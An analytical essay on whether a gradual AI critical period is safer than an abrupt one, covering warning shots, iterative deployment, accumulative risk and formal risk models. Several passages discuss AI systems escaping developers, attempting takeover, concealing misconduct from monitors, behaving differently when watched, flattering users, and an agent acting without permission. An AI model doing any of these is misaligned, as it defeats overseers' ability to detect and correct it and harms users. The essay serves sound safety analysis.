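# Is a gradual critical period for AI safer, or only harder to recognize?

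## What a gradual critical period is, and what the two views predict

Advanced AI could become dangerous in a single abrupt step or over many small ones. Many researchers who expect small steps find them reassuring, because they think people will survive the early failures and can learn from them before everything is at stake. Others think people would get used to each new level of danger, and no single event would make them act together. The disagreement affects practical choices, such as whether a company should release its systems early to find out what goes wrong, and whether governments can safely wait for clear evidence of danger before they restrict anything.

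The *critical period* is the time during which AI systems are capable enough that mistakes in building or using them could become catastrophic and permanent. Suppose AI agents run a country's power grid, and a faulty agent could permanently lock out the human operators. The country would be in a critical period from the day this became possible, even if no agent ever did it. A critical period is *gradual* when danger rises in many small steps, with no single moment when the period begins. If the grid's operators handed over forecasting, then routine switching, then emergency switching, and some years later closed the manual control rooms to save money, nobody could name the day a lockout became possible.

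A *partial failure* is a failure that does real but survivable harm, or shows that a safeguard did not work. One example is a coding agent deleting a company's customer database. A *near miss* is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, partly by luck. For example, an agent sends a command that would burst a tank at a chemical plant, and a technician who happens to have stayed late sees it and cancels it. A *warning shot* is an event short of catastrophe that leads people to take a larger danger seriously. An AI system's failed attempt to copy itself out of its developer's computers would be a warning shot if it led governments to tighten the rules for every developer.

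The definition of a warning shot, unlike the other two, depends on how people react. The incident at the chemical plant is a near miss regardless, but it becomes a warning shot only if the industry changes its practice as a result. It never becomes one if the managers conclude that their technicians have the situation under control.

### Speed and continuity

People often confuse how fast AI capability grows with whether it grows without jumps. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified "takeoffs", the transitions from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, by how long they last. In his scheme, as described in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom expected a slow takeoff to give governments time to react and to let developers test each somewhat stronger system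 without risking everything.

Continuity is a different property. Matthew Barnett, in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), calls progress continuous when it roughly follows the trend expected from past progress, so that no single project gets far ahead of all earlier ones. His example is software that generates pictures of human faces. It produced poor black-and-white images in 2014 and nearly photographic ones about four years later, in late 2018. Each paper along the way improved slightly on the last and used somewhat more computing power.

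A smooth rise may even take less time than a jumpy one. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, the blogger Raemon explains that on a smooth path each generation of AI helps to build the next, whereas a sudden jump tends to mean that nobody seriously applied AI to AI development until near the end. Raemon worries that policy makers who hear the word "slow" will think they have more time than they do. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), assumes that general capability will rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. It makes no such assumption about calendar time, because AI may speed up the research itself, and then a curve that is smooth when plotted against effort can look like a jump when plotted against the date.

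*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) contains a worked case. Capability is a number F that runs from 0, where AI can automate coding, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. It grows according to

dF/dt = φ(F) · x^ε

where x is the computing power that goes into research and φ(F) is how much research a model of capability F gets out of a given amount of it. The calibration makes φ rise exponentially, to ten times its starting value at F = 1. Computing power doubles every six months, but with ε = 1/2 a quadrupling of it only doubles the pace, so growth in computing power alone doubles the pace once a year.

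Capability grows without any sudden jump in the equation, but it takes about 15 months to reach the halfway mark and only about 3 months to cover the rest. By the end it is rising some 28 times as fast as at the beginning. After one year, capability is at about 0.29. An observer who drew a straight line through that year would expect F to take more than two further years to reach 1, but it would take only six months.

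Whether AI research will feed on itself to this degree is uncertain. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated AI progress with computing power and human labor fixed, and found a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of the runs. AI seems to be taking over research tasks fast enough for this to happen, but the amount of research it gets out of each unit of computing power is growing only borderline fast enough. Uncertainty about that growth rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result.

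A gradual critical period might therefore last twenty years, or a year and a half. The hopeful view holds only if the steps are both small and far enough apart in time for people to learn something between them.

### Where the question comes from

The debate goes back to a claim that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, restate in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can safely test their methods of control only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, and must then rely on those methods with AI that is strong enough to do so. The methods would have to work the first time, because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it.

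One reply is that there may be no single first critical attempt. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* that capability grows continuously, so people have "more than one chance to get it right". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, takes a middle position in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts that the first critical attempt must succeed, but argues that people can learn something useful before it.

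In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith ties the phrase "first critical try" to the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. He then asks how many systems this would take, and over how long. If one system could do it alone, the outcome depends on that system's motives. If it would take many systems, each seeking power separately over a long period, people have a chance to intervene. An AI that escapes from its developer in one country is a smaller problem if the next escape comes six months later than if it comes within days, because in six months people may have regained full control. Carlsmith adds that people will not necessarily know when a critical try is under way.

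OpenAI has based a policy on the continuous picture. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, to arrive in one transforming moment. *How we think about safety and alignment* now describes the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It concludes that the way to make the next system safe is *iterative deployment*, which means releasing AI systems in steps and learning from what goes wrong with each. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* called the company's message about pace confusing and asked what "continuous" meant. The question is fair, because a continuous rise can be over in eighteen months.

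### From a failure to a timely correction

Every hopeful account of a gradual critical period depends on the same chain of events, whether or not its author spells it out:

1. A partial failure occurs.
2. Someone notices it.
3. People read it as a warning.
4. A correction follows.
5. The correction comes before the loss is permanent.

In July 2026 OpenAI described a case in which the chain worked on a small scale. A new model built for long tasks had taken unwanted actions without permission during internal use. The company paused internal deployment, rebuilt its monitoring to cover whole sequences of actions, and turned the observed failures into new tests. It found that improvement on those tests led to safer behavior in actual use. But this was an easy case, because the failures happened inside the company and it could stop using the model without asking anyone else.

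**A failure occurs.** On the hopeful view, AI systems will gradually take on longer and more responsible work, and any serious fault in them will cause visible trouble well before it could cause a catastrophe. Barak finds it hard to believe that successive models would hide bad intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. On the worried view, a system that would seize power if it could has little reason to try while it would lose, so the years before it can win may bring many ordinary failures, such as deleted databases, but no attempted takeover. One critic who answered Barak allowed that a system with a 10% chance of success might try anyway if it expected stronger AI to spoil its chances later.

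**Someone notices.** Hopeful writers expect people to notice problems because many people use these systems and AI itself can help. Barnett observes that in a continuous takeoff each new system is only slightly stronger than the older ones that monitor it, so a system that misbehaves after release won't necessarily outmatch its monitors. Worried writers expect a *moving baseline*, where people update their sense of what is normal from recent experience, so slow change looks small to them. The operators of the power grid would compare this year's arrangements with last year's and find little difference.

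**People read it as a warning.** The two views differ most here. On the hopeful view, opinion shifts as failures grow in size and number and the evidence accumulates. But a failure that everyone survives also looks like proof that the safeguards are good enough. After many such failures, a group may develop *normalization of deviance*, in which it comes to treat departures from its own safety standard as acceptable because nothing bad has followed. Repeated alarms can have a similar effect called *alarm fatigue*, a weaker or slower response to alarms after many that needed no action. Research on near misses in other fields directly tests whether people tend to treat them as warnings or as reassurance. Barak concedes that people may explain the failures away, in which case humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all".

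**A correction follows.** The hopeful view relies on developers having good commercial reasons to repair a product that harms its users. But a repair can remove the symptom and leave the cause. A company might train its model until the visible misbehavior becomes rare, keep using it because its own work now depends on it, and build the next model with the same methods. Whatever remains of the fault would then be harder to detect. Christiano is otherwise fairly hopeful about learning from experiment, but he expects that companies will be able to sell valuable AI products without solving the underlying problem of control, so the market will not force them to solve it in time. Larger corrections also become harder every year because of *ratcheting dependence*, which is reliance on a technology that grows in small steps, each harder to reverse than to take. After enough of these steps, switching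 the system off may no longer be a realistic choice. Some corrections also require rival companies or states to stop together, and there is no obvious point at which to do so during a slow rise.

**It comes in time.** The correction has to arrive before an *irreversible loss*, which is a harm nobody can undo, or an option nobody can restore, without unacceptable sacrifice. Speed matters most at this link. A public inquiry that takes a year is quick by ordinary standards, but it would finish too late if the second half of the rise took three months. A long critical period has a different weakness, because the loss may not happen on any particular date. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as an abrupt takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken economies, political institutions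 and public trust until a modest shock causes a collapse. Kasirzadeh draws the accumulative path as a zigzag, with local recoveries along a worsening trend. People living through a recovery could reasonably take it as evidence that the chain was working.

### How both can be true

A gradual danger can be harder to recognize than an abrupt one and still be safer, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose people have a 95% chance of recognizing an abrupt danger, but then only a 20% chance of correcting it in time. Their overall chance of a timely correction is 19%. Now suppose a gradual danger produces ten partial failures. People have only a one-in-eight chance of recognizing each failure as a warning, but if they do, they have an 80% chance of correcting the problem in time. Each failure then has a 10% chance of leading to a timely correction, and if these chances are independent,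 the chance that at least one does is about 65%. The gradual danger is much safer in this example, although each sign of it is far easier to overlook. This assumes that a single timely correction is enough, which is generous.

This result assumes that the ten chances are independent. If people who dismiss the first failure dismiss the other nine for the same reason, ten chances are no better than one, the figure falls back to 10%, and the abrupt danger becomes the safer one. Much of the dispute is therefore factual and depends on how a missed warning changes the chance that people will heed the next.

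Formal models can show which combinations of speed, learning and permanent loss make small steps safer, but not which combination is the real one. Experiments can isolate how people interpret a warning and whether they then act together. Organizational records, field studies of alarms and surveys can show whether repetition weakens people's response outside the laboratory. Histories of slow industrial harms cover the whole process from warning to collective action, including the delays. AI incidents and measurements of dependence show how much of that process is working now and how much time may be left.

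## The arguments for and against gradual danger being safer

Much of the case for a gradual critical period comes from OpenAI, which has to justify releasing one AI system after another. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and write rules.

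### Starting early to go slowly

Altman also had a view about when the transition should begin. AGI might come soon or late, and the takeoff after it might be slow or fast, which makes four combinations. Altman reported that many at OpenAI thought the safest was an early AGI with a slow takeoff. This is odd at first sight, because a late AGI with an equally slow takeoff would leave more time to prepare. The preference needs further premises, and people trying to state the case as strongly as they could have supplied them:

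1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a sudden one.
2. Takeoff is more likely to be slow if it starts early.
3. A month during takeoff does more for safety than a month before it.
4. So developers should give up some time before takeoff to gain time during it.

The second premise relies on *compute overhang*, computing power that developers could use for AI but do not yet. If chips pile up while AI development is on hold, whoever resumes first can use them all at once, causing a jump in capability. An early start would also help companies agree to slow down, because in 2023 only a handful led the field, nearly all of them Western and several openly worried about AI risk. The third premise is plausible because researchers can experiment on powerful systems during takeoff instead of guessing about them, and legislators usually act on things that already exist.

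The value of hurrying depends on how useful a month during takeoff is compared with a month before it. Suppose that hurrying removes two years of preparation and lengthens takeoff by six months. Then it helps only if a month during takeoff is worth more than four months before it, and nobody has measured that ratio.

The main weakness of the argument is that a company can bring AGI closer by working faster but has little control over the speed of takeoff, which depends mostly on how the technology turns out. The company might give up the two years without getting a slower takeoff. Released AI tools also speed up everyone's research, including research on the next AI system, and this shortens the takeoff that the policy is meant to lengthen. And a pause need not create an overhang if governments limit chip production as well as model training, which may be feasible because chip-making depends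 on a fragile supply chain.

### Learning from release

OpenAI's case for iterative deployment, in its 2025 statement on safety, is simpler and does not depend on when AGI arrives. The company argues that real-world use exposes faults that laboratory tests miss, and that it can correct them before it builds the next system, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If a model's risks outweighed its benefits, OpenAI says it might instead test the model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only the tools that the model had made.

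The argument that gradual danger is safer depends on how closely successive systems resemble each other. Nolan (2025), in the Fortune article *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reports Robert Trager's view that iterative deployment works best when a company releases systems very often and changes little each time. Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, was not convinced that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little. OpenAI partly concedes the point, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Nolan that gradual release may expose the public to harmful behavior before the company has dealt with it.

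The reply MIRI published, which gives one author's opinion and not the institute's, finds a tension in OpenAI's picture of the future. OpenAI expects AGI to leave the world more different from today's than today's is from that of the 1500s. A change that large within a few years would be unmanageable even if someone had predicted its course correctly. OpenAI wrote only that the transformation would *start* within a few years, so the contradiction is milder than the reply suggests, but OpenAI gives no reason to think the rest will be slow.

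The same reply objects to how OpenAI handles uncertainty. OpenAI says that it cannot foresee every problem from theory and so must learn by building and testing. The MIRI author answers that a real chance of extinction is a reason to wait, and that no one has a scientific duty to run an experiment that might kill everybody. The reply quotes advertisements from 1954 and 1997 in which the tobacco industry and Mobil Oil pointed to unsettled science when their products came under suspicion. The comparison is unkind, but it raises the question of who has the burden of proof, since a company that expects evidence to arrive gradually can always say that more is coming.

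### What the release of GPT-2 showed

OpenAI supports its new policy with the example of GPT-2, but a former employee disputes its account of that history. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. It withheld the full model out of concern about misuse and gave some news outlets a demonstration version. It later released part of the model, then all of it some months after the announcement. OpenAI now says this approach suits a discontinuous world, where AGI would arrive suddenly and the only way to practice for it is to treat weak systems with far more caution than they seem to need.

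Miles Brundage, who took part in the discussions about releasing GPT-2 and was later OpenAI's head of policy research, says that none of the company's caution had to do with expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. By his account, OpenAI was already practicing iterative deployment, because it released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. Many security experts thanked the company at the time. Nolan reports that Brundage was mainly worried about a burden of proof under which "concerns are alarmist" unless somebody has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

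The outcome does not show who is right about whether the caution was necessary. GPT-2 might have caused little harm because the fears were groundless, or because people had months to prepare for misuse. On the narrower question of what the company did, Brundage has the stronger argument, since a release in stages is hard to describe as the opposite of a gradual one. OpenAI's account also raises a problem for the hopeful view. The company took a precaution, the result was uneventful, and six years later it described the precaution as belonging to an outdated view of the world. If developers learn this way, a run of uneventful releases will lead them to take fewer precautions, whatever the reason nothing happened.

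In his 2023 essay, Altman wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, and promised that OpenAI would then "significantly change our plans" (quoted by a reader under *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond*). The Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares the company to an oil firm that promises to behave admirably once climate change becomes a crisis. The firm can keep pumping oil while it waits for a final proof that never arrives. This is a serious problem for any promise to stop when AI becomes dangerous, because in a gradual critical period there is no particular day when that happens.

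### Using one AI system to check the next

OpenAI also hopes that AI will do much of the work of *alignment*, which means making an AI system's aims match what its makers intend. Checking alignment research is probably easier than producing it, and building an AI that can help may be easier than solving the whole problem without its help. If AI improves gradually, people could use each system they already trust to examine its slightly stronger successor.

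As early evidence, OpenAI cites its finding that AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws in a model's output. It also says it has used its o1 model's reasoning to improve that model's alignment. It adds that nobody has yet proved the approach will work for *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any human.

MIRI's reply points out that the study of critiques dates from June 2022. A year later, OpenAI itself said that its existing techniques would not scale to superintelligence, because they rely on people supervising the AI and people cannot reliably supervise something much smarter than themselves. MIRI adds that nobody knows whether an AI will become useful for alignment before or after it becomes able to cause a catastrophe, or how far apart those two levels of capability are. A slower rise would give people longer between the two, but if the dangerous level comes first,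 they would spend that extra time with an AI that could cause a catastrophe and is not yet useful for alignment.

### Small steps with nowhere to stop

Two episodes from physics suggest that a sharp threshold can make people careful. Before the first nuclear test, scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Before CERN, the European physics laboratory, ran its large particle collider, some people feared that the collisions could destroy the Earth. In both cases, specialists examined the danger and judged it negligible before the work went ahead. Everyone knew which event might cause the disaster, so it was clear when to assess the risk and whom to ask.

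A gradual rise provides no such switch. Researchers may take each small step without a thorough check because it differs so little from the last one. As more steps pass without incident, anyone who still worries starts to look alarmist. Becoming less worried can be reasonable. Suppose somebody thinks it equally likely that AI systems of the present strength are safe or that each release carries a 10% chance of disaster. After ten releases without a disaster, that person should put the chance of the dangerous possibility at about 26%. The reasoning is sound for systems of that strength, but it goes wrong when people extend the reassurance to the next, stronger system, which has no record. When strength rises gradually, there is never an obvious place to stop extending it.

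Two cases are weak evidence, however, and nobody had to give anything up in either one. The bomb project's specialists found no danger, so nobody knows whether the project would have stopped if they had found some. Engineers who move in small steps are also more likely to understand each new system, because it differs little from one they have already studied.

Developers can also set thresholds where no natural ones exist. A company can decide in advance that a model with certain abilities must not go on sale without certain safeguards, and can test for those abilities during training. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one such scheme. These thresholds hold only if the people who set them keep to them. OpenAI describes revision as "a built-in principle" of the framework, so that it doesn't keep using obsolete methods. This is sensible, but it also lets the company move its own stopping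 point, whereas the date of the first nuclear test is fixed.

### A catastrophe without a dangerous system

The arguments so far assume that some AI system eventually becomes dangerous and that people have to notice in time. Kasirzadeh describes an accumulative path in which no single system is an existential threat. Many different AI systems cause small disruptions, which spread through particular connections between the economy, politics and the military and make one another worse. Each disruption leaves society less able to correct the next, until it cannot recover from the final shock.

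Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals have turned household devices into networks for attacking infrastructure, governments watch everybody, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable markets, riots follow, and the authorities cannot restore order because hardly anyone believes them. The crisis ends in wars between states that can no longer cooperate.

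If this is how the danger works, examining AI systems one at a time will not reveal it. Kasirzadeh complains that separate groups study social harms and existential risks with separate vocabularies, and that dangers can build up unnoticed between them. The remedy would be a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the banking system as a whole. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that harm that builds up through repeated everyday conversations with chatbots is harder to recognize and attribute than a single catastrophic event. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes another slow path, in which people lose influence over society as AI takes over their roles in it.

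Jedlička (2026) raises a sociological objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* These scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and people in them lose their jobs and privacy but do almost nothing about it. Disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organized resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, demanding limits on AI. Jedlička thinks that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden social upheaval before the AI exists, even if the technology develops gradually.

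This is a good objection to the claim that nobody would notice, but a weaker reason to expect a correction. Jedlička grants that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and expects that workers and firms who depend on AI for their income may form a powerful bloc to defend it. Resistance to job losses might also do nothing about other dangers. On the other side, Kasirzadeh's claim that society could not recover needs more support. Earlier civilizations fell without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh argues that this collapse would be permanent because the modern world is far more interconnected. Interconnection explains why a failure would spread, but not why nobody could rebuild afterwards.

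### Whether the failures of weak systems predict those of strong ones

Even if partial failures occur and people notice them and take them seriously, the failures help only if what people learn from a weak AI system also holds for a strong one. This is the *transfer problem*. *Will there be warning shots?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) gives two reasons to expect little transfer.

One argument against is that danger may not grow in proportion to capability. An AI that is too weak to be a threat may do nothing alarming. When such systems do misbehave, they do it rarely, clumsily and often in contrived tests, so people easily dismiss it. People then see each slightly better attempt as nothing new, a pattern that the two authors call the Lemoine effect.

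Their other reason is that AI developers do not understand their models as well as NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft. In January 1967, a cabin fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts during a rehearsal on the ground. Engineers traced the probable cause to a wire with worn insulation near a leaky coolant line. Pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin fed the fire, and the crew could not open the hatch without first releasing the cabin pressure, using controls that were behind the flames. NASA could fix each of these problems, and six of the seven Apollo craft it later sent to land on the Moon did so. AI developers cannot trace a model's misbehavior to a faulty part in this way, because they train models instead of assembling them from parts they understand. Instead, they retrain the model until the behavior becomes rare. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of sycophancy,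 the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them, which was still a problem in August 2025, months after several widely reported cases that ended in psychosis or suicide.

The comparison with Apollo is partly fair, but people can learn from an accident without a complete theory of the machine. A failure in real use gives engineers a case that they can reproduce, vary and test remedies against, as OpenAI reported doing with its long-running agents in July 2026. AI abilities are also very uneven. A system may be excellent at programming but poor at judging whether a plan will succeed, so some systems may attempt something dangerous and fail.

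How much of what developers learn from early failures applies to later systems probably depends on the kind of fault. As agents become more capable, they should delete fewer databases because they misunderstood an instruction, but those that conceal what they have done should get better at concealing it. If so, the failures people see most often early in a critical period are the ones that progress would have fixed anyway, and a fall in observed incidents could mean either that the systems have improved or that they hide their misconduct better. To tell which, developers would need a method that does not rely on how a system behaves when it knows it is being watched.

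### What an event must do to work as a warning

Some advocates of an immediate halt to frontier AI development doubt that any warning shot will bring about the response they want. They have set out what such an event would need:

- It has to be likely to happen at all, and to happen while there is still time to act.
- It must make a strong impression.
- It must be sudden, so that people experience it together as a moment.
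- It must be unexpected, because an event that people had already predicted gives them no reason to change their minds.
- People must attribute it to AI.
- It must turn them against further AI development, and not toward more of it.
- Somebody must have a workable policy ready.

Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure can fail to meet the requirements of suddenness and surprise. In 2021 criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the southeastern United States. The company shut the pipeline, drivers queued for gasoline, and the company paid a $4.4 million ransom. That disruption was sudden, but a series of such attacks, each a little worse than the last, could leave people with no shared moment to remember. A 2015 attack that cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours made little lasting impression outside the security profession.

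Surprising people is even harder. Films have shown hackers causing blackouts for decades, specialists have warned about it for years, and it has happened several times. When a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, it fitted what people already expected, whether or not the attackers had used AI. Each attack that people get used to makes the next less surprising, so a later one would have to do exceptional damage or reveal an ability that people did not think AI had.

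These criteria are a framework for judgment, and nobody has tested them against a large set of past events. They also define success narrowly. If the attack in Minnesota led every water company in the country to install manual controls that no hacker could reach, advocates of a halt would count the warning as largely wasted, because AI development would continue. People who doubt that a halt is necessary would consider the same response a timely correction.

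### COVID-19 and the response to a sudden shock

The claim that gradual danger is harder to recognize matters mainly if people would act on a sudden one. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they would, and cite the COVID-19 pandemic. For years beforehand, some biosecurity experts had worried about laboratory accidents, especially in gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses deadlier or more contagious. Then a virus killed millions of people and held the world's attention. Scientists still disagree about whether it came from a laboratory accident. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that it did should have been enough to stop the riskiest experiments, since few people do them and, in the two writers' opinion, they have produced almost nothing of value.

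No such ban followed. In August 2025 the research was continuing largely unhindered around the world, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect a ban has become harder to achieve because the question is now partisan. Countries have also done surprisingly little about cheaper and less controversial measures, such as monitoring wastewater for new viruses or cleaning the air in buildings.

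This is only one case, and it comes from a source that argues against waiting for a disaster. It still counts against the view that a sudden shock brings people to their senses. Governments responded to the disease itself within weeks, at enormous cost, but they mostly failed to prevent the next one, which is the whole purpose of a warning shot. They failed partly because nobody could establish the cause, so the failure may have more to do with attribution than with how people respond to shocks. An AI disaster could easily have the same problem, with the developer, the user and a foreign government all blaming one another.

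A sudden shock can also produce decisive but misdirected action, because people seem to respond with plans that already exist. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had almost nothing to do with them. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that some members of the US government already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them the occasion. A minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough officials had one ready. It could equally help a company with a proposal ready to build stronger AI for defense.

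### Surviving failures instead of stopping them

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capability to keep rising quickly, but think that the speed at which people and organizations can change will limit its effects on society. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so safety cannot depend only on aligning the models or keeping them out of the wrong hands. They want a broad set of defenses centered on *resilience*, which they call the most neglected today. They regard existing institutions as an important source of stability that also needs serious reform.

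On this view, a partial failure can be useful even if it never persuades anyone to slow AI down. If a hospital loses its AI scheduling system for a day and then trains its staff to work without it, the hospital becomes safer without a treaty. Many local corrections like this would also answer Kasirzadeh's worry that each disruption leaves society weaker. But they take effort to maintain. The hospital has to keep paying for training in a skill its staff rarely use, and there will be pressure to stop once the AI has worked well for a few years.

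Resilience also has a limit, because it helps only with failures that leave somebody able to recover. And even if hospitals and courts are slow to adopt AI, an AI company may still move quickly by using AI to build better AI. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously and have begun to test it. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written, and Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. They plan to repeat the tests with stronger models, which is wise, because their case for resilience is much weaker if agents soon become able to do this research.

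### The facts in dispute

Very little of this disagreement is about values, since hardly anyone on either side wants to gamble with human survival. Most of it comes down to matters of fact:

- How many of its predecessor's faults a stronger AI system shares, and whether a repair to one generation still works in the next.
- Whether people who come through a near miss become more careful or more confident. The hopeful view needs them to become more careful at least some of the time.
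- Whether a visible danger point helps rival groups to act together. If it does not, the lack of one costs a gradual critical period very little.
- Whether repeated warnings add up in people's minds or wear them out.
- How long it takes to notice a fault, agree on a remedy and put it in place, compared with the time until the next, stronger system arrives.
- Whether people lose the practical ability to do without AI faster than they learn to control it.

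## Formal models of small risks, learning and irreversible loss

Fifty small risks can add up to a large danger or a modest one, depending on how the risk changes from each step to the next. Suppose that step k of a gradual critical period has a probability p_k of causing a permanent catastrophe. People get through all n steps only if they get through every one, so the chance of a catastrophe somewhere along the way is

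1 − ∏(1 − p_k) = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

Suppose there are 50 steps and the first carries a 1% risk of irreversible loss. If the risk stays at 1% per step, the total risk is about 39.5%. If people learn enough from each step to cut the risk of the next by a tenth, the total is about 9.5%, and further steps would add almost nothing. If they grow complacent and the risk rises by a twentieth at each step, the total is about 88%, and the fiftieth step carries a risk of nearly 11%.

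Small steps are therefore no safer in themselves. Fifty steps, each with a constant 1% risk of disaster, are as dangerous as one leap with a 39.5% risk. Dividing the leap helps only if people use the pauses to make the next step safer. Surviving the first ten steps is only weak evidence that they are doing so, because the chance of surviving them is about 94% if people are learning and 88% if they are growing complacent.

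Spreading the steps over more time can even add danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates two sources of risk. *Step hazard* comes from building a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and depends on how far capability rises, however long that takes. *State hazard* comes from having a system of a given strength in use, and builds up each month. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. A slower rise has the same step hazard but more months of state hazard, so it is safer only if people use the extra months to learn how to protect themselves.

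### Counting near misses

What people learn depends on which events they count. Imagine that an AI agent has controlled a chemical plant through 100 operations, with three near misses and no crash. Its design is either safe or unsafe:

| Design | Near misses | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 in 1,000 operations | 1 in 100,000 operations |
| Unsafe | 1 in 50 operations | 1 in 1,000 operations |

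A manager who counts only crashes sees a clean record. The probability of that record is 0.99999^100, or about 99.9%, for the safe design and 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, for the unsafe one. The record is therefore about 1.1 times as likely if the design is safe.

A manager who counts near misses compares 0.02³ × 0.98^97 for the unsafe design with 0.001³ × 0.999^97 for the safe one. Each near miss is 20 times more likely under the unsafe design, so three of them favor "unsafe" by 8,000 to 1. The 97 quiet operations multiply that ratio by about 0.155, which reduces it to about 1,200 to 1. If both managers began 100 to 1 confident that the design was safe, the first is now 110 to 1 confident that it is safe, and the second is about 12 to 1 confident that it is unsafe.

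The second manager could still be wrong, because the table leaves out a third kind of design, one with frequent near misses and a very dependable last safeguard. Suppose this design has a near miss in 1 of 50 operations and a crash in only 1 of 100,000. The near misses can't distinguish it from the unsafe design, and the lack of crashes favors it by only 1.1 to 1. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 3,000 operations without a crash. So someone who says the near misses prove the safeguards work may be right, but needs separate evidence about the last safeguard, such as a test that deliberately removes the earlier ones.

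A gradual critical period may produce many near misses where an abrupt one produces none. This is an advantage, but a manager who counts only crashes does not benefit from it.

### A baseline that follows the danger

The moving baseline can also be put into an equation. Let danger rise by d at each step, and let people judge it by the gap between the present danger and what they regard as normal. After each step, their idea of normal closes a fraction a of that gap. The gap they feel at the next step is

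g_next = (1 − a) · g + d

The gap stops growing when the amount people get used to at each step, a · g, equals the new danger d, which happens at g = d/a. With d = 1 and a = 0.2, the gap goes from 1 to 1.8 to 2.44 and levels off at 5. If people would act at a gap of 10, they never act. At step 50 the danger has risen by 50 but feels like 5, about the same as at step 20. If they had kept the original baseline, they would have acted at step 10. They would also have acted immediately if the first ten units of danger had arrived together, which is why the worried view prefers an abrupt danger.

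But people eventually notice an accelerating danger even when their baseline moves. If danger grows by 5% a step instead of by a fixed amount, the felt gap settles at a constant share of the danger, r/(r + a), where r is the growth rate. Here that share is one fifth, so the alarm sounds when danger reaches about 50. With the baseline fixed at the starting danger of 1, it would have sounded at 11. People therefore notice at more than four times the danger, and if it is rising fast, they may have little time left to act.

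The result depends on a, which sets how quickly the standard adjusts. Researchers have estimated how quickly people's idea of normal weather adjusts, but there seems to be no such estimate for AI. An easy remedy, at least in principle, is to record the original standard and compare each new system with it as well as with its predecessor.

### The value of waiting before a permanent step

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis changes when a step cannot be undone. Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied development projects with uncertain environmental harm in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Their reasoning also applies to the power grid whose operators are considering closing the manual control rooms.

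Suppose closing the rooms saves $10 million a year for two years and is irreversible. There is a 20% chance that the AI agents have a serious fault, which would do $70 million of damage in the second year if the rooms were closed. Whatever the operators do, they will learn at the end of the first year whether the agents have the fault.

- Closing now is worth 20 − 0.2 × 70 = $6 million on average.
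- Never closing is worth nothing.
- Waiting a year and then deciding is worth 0.8 × 10 = $8 million, because the operators close the rooms only if the agents prove sound.

An analyst who compared only the first two choices would close the rooms at once, but waiting is better. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the value of the information gained by waiting as

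E[max(close, keep)] − max(E[close], E[keep])

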